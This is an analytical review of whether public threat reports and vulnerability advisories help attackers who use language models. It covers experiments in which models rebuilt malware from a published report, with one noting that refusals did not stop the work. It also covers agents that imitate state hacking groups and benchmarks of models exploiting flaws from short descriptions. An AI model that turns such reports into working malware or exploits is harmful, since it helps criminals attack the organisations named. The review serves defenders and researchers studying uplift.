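# Do Public Security Reports Help Attackers Who Use AI Models?

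## What is in a public threat report, and what would count as helping an attacker?

A threat report is a public account of a computer attack, or of the people who carry out such attacks, written to help others detect and stop them. An advisory is a shorter, narrower public notice that a product has a security flaw, usually with a catalogue number (a CVE) and a score for the flaw's severity. Anyone, including professional attackers, has always been able to read both kinds of document. But language models can now turn a prose description of a program into a program, so an attacker may be able to use a warning written for defenders as a specification.

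Whether it does so to any important degree depends on what these documents contain, and on what an attacker could have managed without them.

### Who publishes and who reads

The US standards agency's *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) lists government response teams, industry sharing centres, software makers' own security teams, commercial security firms and independent researchers as sources of advisories. Agencies from different countries also publish together. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the US cyber-defence agency CISA, also carries the names of the National Security Agency and of Japanese and Dutch counterparts.

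Security companies write most of the longer threat reports, for both commercial and public-spirited reasons. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues, writing for the security company Trend Micro, describe publications as a side effect of research for defensive products. They list benefits that range from public awareness to help for teams responding to an incident. However, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026), in *A SoK for SoCs*, cite a measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats and only 17% shared what they learned.

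The readers of threat reports include the security teams of ordinary organisations. *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025) found that 90% of the teams surveyed collected information from outside, while 64% used their own internal sources. Some 77% used the information for threat hunting, which means searching one's own network for an intruder that no alarm has caught. The following year's survey drew on 401 professionals and had separate questions for 67 security chiefs. *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (SANS Institute, 2026) reports that 79% of the chiefs prioritised information about flaws that attackers are actively targeting, and 77% prioritised information about the specific ways attackers work. Attackers would probably be very interested in both subjects too.

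Attackers read this material. Flores and colleagues cite leaked internal chats in which members of Conti, a ransomware gang, discussed public posts about themselves and their rivals.

Publishing a report doesn't automatically help defenders either. An engineer has to read it, pick out the useful clues, write searches that a monitoring tool can run, and adjust them until they stop raising false alarms. In *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG*, Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal (2026) estimate that this takes two to ten engineer-days for one good report, and say that most new reports never become a running detection.

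### An invented report, taken apart

Suppose a security firm publishes a four-page report on a gang it calls Grey Heron, which has been breaking into ClinicDesk, a program that dental practices use to book appointments. (The gang and the program are imaginary.) The report contains a list of file fingerprints and server addresses, two pages on how the gang works, and a dozen lines of the gang's code. The firm identifies the faulty part as the calendar-import feature of ClinicDesk 4.1, gives the flaw's CVE number, and notes that version 4.2 fixes it. The report ends with a video in which the firm's researchers use the flaw to make a test machine display a picture.

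**Indicators.** The fingerprints and addresses are indicators of compromise, which are specific traces of an attack. A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short value computed from a file's contents, and two different files almost never share one. A dental practice's IT contractor can load the list into a blocking tool in minutes, and a match is close to proof of trouble. But the list goes out of date quickly. *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security researcher David Bianco, ranks the traces of an attack by how much trouble it causes the attacker when defenders can act on them, with fingerprints and addresses at the bottom. Kabra and colleagues estimate that changing a file's fingerprint takes an attacker under an hour, moving to a new server takes a day or two, and redesigning a way of working takes months.

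The list is nearly useless to someone who wants to build an attack, because it identifies Grey Heron's old files and doesn't explain how to make new ones. Only Grey Heron has a real use for it, since its members can see which of their servers they have lost.

**Behaviour description.** The two pages on method might say that the gang writes to receptionists posing as a supplier, waits until the practice has closed, and copies patient lists in small batches. Security professionals call such behaviour tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), in rising order of detail. This part of the report has the most lasting value for defenders. Kabra and colleagues had a model draft detection plans from one published report by two methods, then considered which detections would still fire if the attackers changed every address, domain name and fingerprint in it. The plan based mainly on behaviour kept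 all of its detections, while the one based mainly on literal traces kept 29%. This is a single case, but plans from nine reports showed the same tendency.

The builder probably gains most here too, and for the same reason. A description of behaviour stays useful after an attacker changes servers because it records the attack's design, including the steps, their order and their purpose. Vasan and colleagues provide some incidental evidence of how much these descriptions can convey. They needed realistic attack data to test tools for defenders, so they reconstructed attacks from the full text of five published incident reports and ran them step by step in a closed network of their own. Each attack had between 10 and 22 steps and touched four to eight machines. The researchers were specialists with a laboratory, and nobody was defending the network, but their work shows that a good report can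 give people who already know the trade enough information to reproduce an attack.

**Named component.** The report gives the name and version of the faulty part, so a practice can check whether it runs ClinicDesk 4.1 and, if so, install 4.2. Defenders can hardly do without this information. Someone building an attack also learns where to look, which may save them from searching the whole program, although the patch may show the location more precisely.

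Defenders use the code excerpts in a threat report to write rules that recognise the same code elsewhere, even in a file with a new fingerprint. Two excerpts of the same length can differ completely in how much they help someone build a similar tool, depending on which lines the publisher chose. Lines that show the gang's odd habit of naming its files after water birds are excellent for recognition and no help in building anything, but lines that contain the one difficult step could help a builder.

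A **proof of concept** is code or a recording that shows a flaw can be exploited, often short of a usable attack. A defender can use the code to test whether a machine is vulnerable and whether the patch fixed it, and either form may persuade a reluctant manager to pay for the repair. A recording may show an attacker only that the exploit is possible, so they know the search for it won't be wasted. Working code could do the hardest part of the attacker's job. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from CERT/CC, a long-established American coordination centre for software flaws, notes that a coordinated announcement typically omits the proof of concept to slow attackers down.

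Publishers also practise redaction, which means removing chosen details from a document before publishing it, mostly to protect the victim. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners, and 17 named the exposure of private or organisational information as a difficulty in sharing. In their worked example, the analyst deletes an employee's email address and the names of internal machines but keeps the attacker's server address and the number of the exploited flaw, which recipients need. This kind of redaction protects the dental practice but does not remove the material the builder could use. Publishers may also produce a separate file on the same incident for a closed group of trusted partners. Under tiered access, publishers check who may see sensitive details and give more of them to people they trust more.

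### Before and after the patch

The value of the ClinicDesk report to an attacker also depends on its date. A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of it or has a patch. An n-day is a flaw that the vendor has disclosed and patched, but that attackers can still exploit on systems without the patch.

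Definitions of "zero-day" vary a little. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. By that definition, Google's threat analysts tracked 90 in 2025, up from 78 in 2024. NIST's glossary instead defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown flaw. CERT/CC has avoided the term in some of its guidance.

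A flaw can start as a zero-day and become an n-day. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server that at least two groups exploited as a zero-day in 2025. Three more groups exploited it as an n-day after patches came out in late July, when every unpatched server was still vulnerable.

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of managing this sequence. Whoever finds the flaw tells the vendor first and the public once a patch is ready. An embargo is an agreement among those who hear early to stay silent until a set date. Many researchers instead give vendors a fixed 90-day deadline, a practice that Google's Project Zero made well known. PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses* explains that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams,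 recommends no fixed period and encourages an embargo. The timing matters because publishing details of a zero-day gives them to attackers before users have a patch to install. Publishing details of an n-day also helps attackers write exploits, but users have a chance to install the patch before those exploits are ready.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much more likely, faster or cheaper an aid makes an attack, compared with the attacker's next best option. If an attacker reads a report and then breaks into a dental practice, the report may have provided no uplift, because the break-in might have happened anyway.

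In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined marginal risk as the risk that openly released models add to that of existing technology, and found that research at the time was insufficient to determine it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gets from a model compared with public documents, search engines and ordinary software. One company safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets a threshold for "material uplift", measured "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

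All of these comparisons include public documents in the baseline, which is appropriate for judging a model but not for judging a threat report. The report is itself a public document, so if people on both sides of a comparison have it, the result can't show its effect. To measure that effect, an experimenter also has to withhold the report from some people.

These four situations can be illustrated with four hypothetical groups of a hundred would-be attackers, all of similar skill and facing the same target. The success rates below are invented.

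| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the report** | 2% | 10% |
| **With the report** | 6% | 30% |

Without a model, the report raises the success rate by 4 percentage points, from 2% to 6%. With a model, it raises the rate by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. The worry about public reports and language models is about this 16-point difference. If the last figure were 14% instead of 30%, the report would add 4 points with or without a model. Models would still be a problem, and reports would still help some attackers, but the arrival of models would not be a new reason to publish less.

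The same 16 points can also be attributed to the model. A company that tests its model only on people who have the report will see success rise from 6% to 30% and announce an uplift of 24 points. Without the report, the model adds only 8 points, so two-thirds of its apparent effect depends on the report. Most of the report's apparent effect likewise depends on the model, because the 16 points appear only when people have both.

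How much a model adds to the report's effect depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a ratio, dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. By the same arithmetic, the report triples the success rate both without a model (from 2% to 6%) and with one (from 10% to 30%), so its effect is the same in both cases. In percentage points, its effect is five times as large with a model (20 points rather than 4). Points are the better guide to harm because the harm to dental practices depends on the number of break-ins. The ratio also fails when the starting rate is zero, because any success makes it infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a flag for a new capability, which seems sensible as long as the flag isn't taken as a measure of size, since even a rise from zero to 1% triggers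 it.

The same comparison can be made with time. Suppose a successful attack takes 40 hours with neither aid, 30 with the report, 20 with the model and 5 with both (these numbers are also invented). The report then saves 10 hours without the model and 15 with it. Finishing times need more care than success rates because only people who finish have one. Those who finish unaided are probably the most skilled in their group, so their times make the unaided condition look faster than it would be for everyone else.

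### Which cells the studies fill

Hardly any research covers the whole table. Most trials with human participants compare people who have public sources with people who also have a model, which is the bottom row. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, 153 participants with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks. One arm could use the internet but not language models, and the other could use both. Other biological trials share that design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists past studies, including an early exercise with 15 teams that compared a model plus the web with the web alone. Everyone in these trials had access to public documents, so the trials can't show what the documents contributed.

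*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also uses four groups, but different ones: experts, novices without AI, models on their own, and novices with models. This design is useful for testing whether the person adds anything to the model, but it does not compare people with and without a particular document. The same is true of the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues call the minimum for a sound study: people with ordinary tools, the model by itself, and people with the model.

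At the other extreme, demonstrations in which researchers give a model a report and ask for the malware, as Flores and colleagues did, fill only the bottom right-hand cell. A 30% success rate there could occur whether the report added 20 percentage points or none. The missing control is the same model given the same request without the report. It would cost much less than filling the left-hand column because it requires no human participants.

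### Skill changes every cell

The invented figures were for people of similar skill, and they would differ for other groups. An expert might succeed 60% of the time with neither aid, 75% with the report, 70% with the model and 80% with both. The report adds 15 points without the model but only 10 with it, so the worrying difference is now negative. For this expert, the report and the model partly replace each other. A beginner who can't follow the report at all might never succeed without the model, with or without the report, but succeed 1% of the time with the model alone and 12% with both. The report helps the beginner only in combination with the model, which supplies the understanding that the report assumes. If public reports have become more dangerous, we would expect to see it first among people who could not previously use them.

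Studies disagree on whether AI helps novices or skilled people more. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial at the research institute RAND with 157 people, half of whom had AI tools. On the easiest chain of attack tasks, AI raised completion by 18 points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. With so few participants, most of the differences in the trial could have been due to chance. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) instead reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones in a contest run by the training company Hack The Box. But only 120 teams used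 AI agents while 958 did not, so teams presumably chose for themselves, and those that chose agents may differ from the rest in other ways. The randomised trial is therefore better evidence, though still weak.

Attackers differ in more than skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states, and warns against applying an estimate for one to another. A state may get little relative uplift because it can already do so much, but its specialists and equipment may let it achieve more with a small improvement. The argument is about biology, but it also applies to software security. For example, an employee of the company that makes ClinicDesk doesn't need a report to learn that the calendar import is faulty.

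The table will also go out of date as models improve. A few months after the RAND trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions by themselves (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agents solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. Human participants had almost never completed the harder challenges, even with the chatbots of 2025. The challenges were passive systems that nobody was defending, so real targets should be harder. Still, the result matters for the top right-hand cell. If a model succeeds 90% of the time without a report, a report can add at most 10 percentage points. As models improve, the uplift from public reports may therefore grow for a while, because the models become able to use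 the reports, and later shrink, because they no longer need them. The point at which it peaks for a given kind of target is an empirical question.

### The next best source

The "without the report" row is based on the assumption that the attacker has no substitute for the report, but there often is one. The vendor may have released a patch, which can show where the flaw was, or another firm may have written about the same gang. After the security company Mandiant published its report on the hacking group APT1 in February 2013, several others followed, as Bianco recalled, including one from Symantec and one from the US government.

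Other attackers may also find a flaw for themselves. Charrier and colleagues describe a flaw that one criminal group exploited in July 2025 and other attackers exploited during the same period, all before a patch existed. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation now begins, on average, about a week before the patch. Attackers that early do not need a public notice. But the average covers only the first attackers to exploit each flaw. The three groups that began attacking SharePoint after the patches may have learned of the flaw from public sources or from one another.

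The Grey Heron report could add much less to an attacker's success rate than the 20 percentage points in the table. If an attacker with a model and the patch, but no report, would succeed 29% of the time, the report adds only 1 point. It adds nothing if a rival firm has already published the same details.

The details in a report can help attackers even if withholding that one report would have changed nothing. Suppose three firms publish equivalent accounts of Grey Heron on the same day, and attackers couldn't get the same details from a patch or any other source. Each firm can truthfully say that its own silence would have made no difference, because the other two accounts would still be available. Yet together the three accounts are worth the full 20 points to attackers with a model. A single publisher therefore needs an estimate of the uplift from its own report, while an agency or industry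 body setting a rule for all publishers needs an estimate for all the reports together. If one firm had published a week before the others, its report would have had its own uplift for that week only.

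## Can a language model rebuild malware from a published report?

Researchers at Trend Micro published the best-known attempt in September 2025, using one of the company's own reports. Robert McArdle, who directs the company's forward-looking threat research, said in *How ‘Vibe-Coded’ Copycat Attacks Could Muddy the Cyber Waters* (Williams, 2025) that his team had been using AI to write quick trial programs and got better results from more detailed specifications. It then occurred to them that a detailed account of malware (software written to do harm on someone else's machine) is "effectively a specification for what the malware does".

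Flores and colleagues wanted to know whether the detailed descriptions of malware behaviour that the security industry publishes make it possible to create the malware itself. They used an analysis of the toolkit of Earth Alux, which Trend Micro describes as a China-linked group that steals data from organisations in the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America. The toolkit has several programs that work in stages. Some only load others, and one is a backdoor, which lets an intruder control a machine remotely. The researchers gave the text to Anthropic's model Claude 4 Opus through Cline, a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor. This is a form of vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in everyday language and has the model write the code.

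The model planned the work and wrote a first version in Python, and the researchers then had the code regenerated in C. The code imitated the malware's first-stage backdoor, one of its loading programs, and its methods of communicating and remaining on a machine. Refusals did not stop the work. Flores and colleagues judged that the result resembled the original as far as the report had disclosed it, and that more detailed reports help models write more accurate code.

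Flores and colleagues wrote that most reports would still leave work for someone with technical skill, and in their second account they described the code as incomplete fragments. McArdle made the remaining work sound smaller in ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports*, where he said the code needed "a little bit of tweaking". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a repair that is small for a professional malware analyst may be impossible for a beginner. The researchers also suggested that people who can't program could now build something that partly works, and that work that once took weeks now takes hours. But they published no timings and don't describe any trial with beginners.

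### How much the report contributed

The experiment is a demonstration by experts using one report. Flores and colleagues don't say how many attempts they made, how many produced working code, or how they scored the resemblance. The claim about detail is plausible, but they don't describe giving the model a shorter version of the same report and comparing the results. That comparison would be easy to run and useful to publishers.

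The lack of a comparison with a model that had no report matters because the report may not have helped equally with making the code work and making it look like Earth Alux's. The code partly worked, but Claude 4 Opus could probably have written some sort of backdoor from its general knowledge of programming. It could hardly have made the code look like Earth Alux's without the report, unless its training data already included an account of the toolkit. That resemblance is mainly useful to someone who wants investigators to blame Earth Alux, while an attacker who only wants to get into a network cares whether the code works.

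Press accounts blurred several of these points, including which models the paper names. Flores and colleagues name Claude 4 Opus and later mention other models. heise's *Vibe malware* attributes the code to a different class of model and doesn't mention Claude, while Technology Magazine's *Trend Micro* mentions Claude only when discussing a separate extortion campaign. This discrepancy matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment or know whether the model's developer could have prevented the result.

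Some outlets also reported the laboratory result as something criminals already do, which the experiment didn't test. ITPro claimed in a headline that hackers are already using AI on threat reports to write malware, and Technology Magazine described criminals doing the same. McArdle was more careful when he spoke to ITPro. He said that criminals discuss vibe coding on their forums and that some existing malware looks vibe-coded, but he presented copying a published analysis as a "what if" that his team then tried. A later section covers the field evidence on whether real attackers do it.

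### No repeat, but a near relative

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a 2026 model, so the need for skilled people to finish the code has been shown only for 2025 models. McArdle told Williams to expect drastically better technology within six months. A good repeat would need a new report as well as a new model, because the training data of later models may include both the Earth Alux analysis and the articles about the experiment.

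Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) describes the nearest thing to a repeat. VoidLink is a large, well-made malware framework with tools for attacking cloud systems. Its developer, probably one person, had an AI coding tool write a development plan and then build the program from it. About a week after the project began, the program worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. The developer carelessly left the plans and source code on an open server, where Check Point's researchers found them. The researchers gave the plans to a model in the same coding tool, and the model gradually produced code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content.

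Check Point Research attributes the close match to the precision of the documents, which left the model little room for interpretation. This fits Trend Micro's claim about detail. However, VoidLink's plans were instructions for building the program, with coding rules, feature lists and tests that each part had to pass. Threat analysts start from a finished program and the traces it left, and their reports leave out most of what a builder would have to decide. The VoidLink test therefore probably shows about the most that a text can help a model, and public reports probably help less. Check Point's researchers didn't score the resemblance either, and they noted that a person still had to do the testing and integration.

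### Turning reports into test attacks

Defenders also have a reason to turn reports into attacks. In adversary emulation, a security team imitates a known attacker on a test network to see whether its alarms go off. Preparing such a test by hand is slow. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts only 14 ready-to-run scenarios released between 2019 and 2025 by MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. Several research groups have therefore tried to automate the work, and they measured their results much more carefully than Trend Micro did.

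Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Sands to Mansions*, built a system called AURORA and used it to make test attacks from 250 reports. Unlike Trend Micro, they also compared attacks generated with and without a report's guidance. They made one of each for 50 reports, then counted how many of the techniques in each attack also appeared in the report. The average was 17.0 with the report and 13.0 without it, a statistically significant rise of about 30%.

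Roughly three-quarters of the overlap (13 of 17) appeared even when the system ignored the report, presumably because many attacks share the same steps. Without this comparison, all 17 would have seemed to come from the report. But the comparison measures only resemblance to the reported attack, so it doesn't show whether the report made an attack more likely to work.

AURORA doesn't rebuild malware either. It assembles attacks from 5,555 ready-made actions in existing security-testing tools, and when a report names malware that isn't available, it substitutes a general-purpose tool. Wang and colleagues also tried it on Silver Fox, a recently identified group for which they had only a few isolated techniques. Professional testers supplied three steps of the group's attack, and AURORA added nine from its own stock to complete it. The result is a plausible attack that includes some of Silver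 Fox's methods, which is enough for testing detection systems. Three published systems did notably worse on AURORA's attacks than on the older data researchers usually test them with.

Choi and colleagues came closer to the situation that worries publishers, because their system has a language model write the commands from the report. They tested four models on 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency, running each model five times on each report. The reports are unusually detailed, averaging about 42 pages and including commands and file paths from real intrusions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall, attacks averaged 27 steps. About 70% of the steps ran on the first try and 84% ran after automatic repairs, and all 11 attacks reached their final goal. Writing and repairing the commands took about three minutes and cost about 35 cents per report.

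The attacks were weakest on completeness, reproducing only 52% of the techniques in the reports. This figure may be slightly too low, since in one report that the researchers examined closely, some of the missing techniques had been merged into other steps. Faulty command syntax caused about half of the failures, and the repairs fixed only a third of all failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher success rate of 88%, but its attacks were half as long and less faithful to the reports.

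Choi and colleagues then tried ten reports from AURORA's collection and compared their results with AURORA's published attacks. Reports in that collection are on average about a fifth as long as the Korean reports.

| System and reports | Steps that ran at first | Steps that ran after repair | Reported techniques reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 11 long reports | 70% | 84% | 52% |
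| Choi and colleagues, 10 shorter reports | 33% | 65% | 35% |
| Wang and colleagues' AURORA, same 10 reports | 61% | no separate figure | 24% |

The fall from 70% to 33% is the best numerical support so far for the idea that detail helps a model, and Choi and colleagues think missing detail is the likely cause. The support is still weak, because the two sets of reports came from different publishers and the researchers ran them on different test networks. Among the 11 Korean reports, which they ran under similar conditions, the first-try success rate had no clear relation to report length. The model reproduced the largest share of techniques (70%) from the shortest report, and only 42% from the longest. This suggests that a publisher can't judge a report's risk by its length, since a page of exact commands may matter more than thirty pages of background. It doesn't show that detail is useless,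 because a long report lists more techniques than 27 steps can cover.

AURORA's 61% suggests a limit to what publishers could achieve by removing detail. AURORA was given the same short reports but drew on commands that already worked, so more of its steps ran on the first try. A good library of attack tools can partly replace the detail missing from a report, and many such libraries are public.

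An attacker would face harder conditions than these systems did. Choi and colleagues switched off the antivirus software, prepared the network to suit each report, and gave the model a description of the machines and accounts on it. Wang and colleagues assumed that the user knows the target's software and its flaws. Someone who has read about Grey Heron, the imaginary gang from the previous section, knows none of these details about a particular dental practice. The 84% is a rate for steps run on a prepared network without antivirus software, so it doesn't measure the chance of a successful break-in.

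### Copycats and the question of blame

If a report most clearly helps a model by making its code resemble existing malware, the clearest danger may be to attribution, which means deciding who was behind an attack. Flores and colleagues made this their second main finding. Attackers have long posed as other groups by using their tools and servers, and some North Korean groups have put Russian text into their programs. A model that can copy a published description makes such imitation easier and more exact. heise concluded that the technique would appeal less to newcomers than to groups that want to mislead investigators. That seems right for the code that Trend Micro obtained, which already resembled another group's malware but still needed an expert's work.

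Flores and colleagues replied that the problem mainly affects analysts who rely on matching behaviour or indicators of compromise. They recommend the diamond model, in which an analyst considers the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims together. A copied backdoor reproduces only part of the adversary's capabilities. It doesn't give the copyist Earth Alux's servers or a reason to target the same victims. McArdle told Williams that an analyst who can link all four elements is probably right, while one who only matches files will now be wrong much more often. A careful impostor could also choose plausible victims, so the method makes a false trail harder to create but doesn't rule one out.

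*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that AI undermines identifying attackers by their behaviour altogether. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient attacker, usually working for a state. The researchers told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five well-known groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean), using the groups' public profiles in MITRE's catalogue. The agents attacked two test networks, with ten runs on each, against AI defenders that had a 30-minute head start. They succeeded in all ten runs on the network of a fictional company. On a military network with stronger internal barriers, all ten runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

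In the successful attacks, between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that almost anyone with access to a model could plausibly impersonate a state. But these percentages lack a comparison, as Trend Micro's experiment did. The profiles are long and contain many common techniques, so an agent with no instructions to imitate anyone might also have scored well. To show that an agent resembled the Russian group APT28 in particular, we would also want to know how well its behaviour matched the other four profiles.

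Other results in the same study suggest that the imitation was fairly shallow. All five versions began with the same techniques. In eight of the ten successful attacks, the agents took over the defenders' own management software, a technique that appears in none of the profiles. The agents wrote no custom malware and made no serious attempt to hide their traces, although several of the real groups are known for both. Balassone and colleagues describe the imitation as "too generic", and argue that this is a problem in its own right, because attackers who use the same model will all look alike. Investigators would then be unable to tell groups apart, which is a different threat from a false trail that could lead them to act on a wrong attribution.

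Neither Trend Micro's paper nor *Synthetic APTs* describes the test that would settle the matter, in which experienced analysts receive a mix of real and copied attacks and have to say who was responsible. The existing evidence of analysts being misled comes from cases where the attackers looked unfamiliar or better resourced than they were, which didn't require a threat report. Check Point's researchers first took VoidLink for the work of a coordinated team. They learned of the AI's role from the developer's carelessness, not from the malware, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). SecurityWeek quotes a researcher who said that AI had given a group called GreyVibe "a largely fresh operational profile", which made it harder to track.

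The harm from a successful copy would also depend on who is investigating. Governments base sanctions, indictments and diplomatic protests on attribution, so a convincing false trail could have serious consequences. A dental practice mostly needs to stop the intruder, whoever it is, and an attacker's copying may make that easier. McArdle pointed out to Williams that malware that copies known behaviour is more predictable, and that a detection written for the original might also catch the copy.

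## How much must a public notice reveal before a model can write the exploit?

To imitate a gang's malware, a model needs a long description of how the malware behaves. It may need much less text to exploit a flaw in ordinary software, because an attacker can often obtain the software, and the notice only has to identify which part has the flaw. The evidence on exploiting flaws is better than the evidence on rebuilding malware, because several research groups have varied how much they told a model about a flaw and counted how often it succeeded.

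### An advisory or nothing

Fang, Bindu and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). ("One-day" is another name for an n-day.) They collected 15 flaws in open-source software, 14 of them from the CVE catalogue, and reproduced them on isolated machines. They built a simple agent around OpenAI's GPT-4, with a web browser, a terminal, web search and tools for writing code, and gave it the catalogue's description of each flaw. The agent had five tries at each flaw and exploited 13 of the 15 at least once, which is the study's much-quoted 87%. A single try worked 40% of the time. Nine weaker models and two open-source scanning tools exploited none of the flaws.

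When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions, the agent exploited one flaw out of 15, or 7%.

Fifteen flaws is a small sample, but the difference between 13 successes and one is too large to be luck. Memorization probably doesn't explain it either, since 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of those. A bigger problem is that the agent could search the web and use the description to find other material about the same flaw, so the 80-point gap may reflect the value of that material as well as the advisory itself.

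Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, which explains part of the gap between its results with and without the descriptions. But the descriptions also helped with flaws the agent could find by itself. Without them, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. With them, it failed on only two of the 15 flaws, so it must have exploited at least three of the five. This may be because the agent no longer had to divide its effort among several guesses. The study didn't test anything in between, such as giving the agent only the product's name and the type of flaw, so publishers can't determine from it which part of an advisory helped the agent.

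### What newer models do with two dozen words

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, built from 1,507 historical flaws in 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the source code of the faulty version and must produce an input that crashes it but not the repaired version. The researchers can supply the code alone, add a short description of the flaw, add a record of the crash that names the functions involved, or add the patch as well. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions from the developers' notes on each fix, and half are 24 words or shorter.

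With GPT-4.1 as its model, the agent succeeded on 3.5% of the flaws when given only the code and on about 9% when also given the description. Crash records and patches raised its success further. The description added only 6 percentage points, compared with 80 in the earlier study. The two studies used different software, goals and numbers of tries, but part of the gap is probably because GPT-4.1 couldn't make much use of the description. It had to construct an input that would reach the flaw through a large program, and it usually failed even when the description gave the flaw's rough location.

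*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) sets up a similar comparison for web applications. Agents try to break into a flawed application either with the official description of the flaw or with no information about it. The benchmark has only 40 flaws, so a difference of a few percentage points between the two settings would amount to one or two flaws.

Models have since become much better at using CyberGym's short descriptions. The best CyberGym result that Wang, Shi and colleagues reported in 2025 was 22%, on a sample of 300 flaws. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8% and a version for verified defenders had scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines, reached 85.3% in a run that Ding and Wu (2026) examined in detail in *On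 the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*.

Ding and Wu checked whether the model's 1,286 successes had used the flaw in question. In 89 of them it seemed to have used a different flaw, and another ten were unclear. Leaving these out lowers the score to 78.8%. The checking relied partly on a language model, and Ding and Wu say that someone else should review the judgements. They also found mismatched materials in 22% of the tasks, including 110 in which both the description and the patch pointed to the wrong flaw. Small differences between scores in the eighties therefore probably mean little, but these errors are much too small to explain the score's rise from 22% to about 80%.

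Making a program crash falls far short of breaking into it, however. In ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws, the model has to run code of its own choosing on the target. Neowin reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 26% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5%. Only an estimated 60–70% of the flaws permit such an attack, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so these scores somewhat understate the models' ability. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, all of which permit or probably permit such an attack, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on it.

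Models receive a description in both of those tests. OpenAI, however, tests its models on CVE-Bench without one, according to Epoch AI. For the strongest models, we therefore have scores with a notice on some sets of flaws and without one on others, but very few scores for the same flaws under both conditions.

### When nobody mentions the flaw

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 920 flaws of the same general kind without describing any of the flaws to them. Each agent had up to 90 minutes and $10 to find a flaw, write an input that triggered it and repair the code. GPT-5.4 caused a crash in 67.9% of the tasks but found and repaired the intended flaw in only 22.2%, mostly because the crashes came from other flaws.

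The right baseline depends on whether the attacker wants a particular flaw. If any flaw will do, the baseline is closer to 67.9%, and a description can add at most about 32 points. If the attacker wants a particular flaw, the baseline is 22.2%, and GLM-5.3's 78.8% with a description suggests that the description still helps a lot. This comparison is rough because the models, budgets and sets of flaws differ, and only the agents in the second study had to repair anything. Attackers do have a reason to want a particular flaw, since many crashes are of no use to them, while an advisory with a high severity score identifies a flaw that somebody has already judged dangerous.

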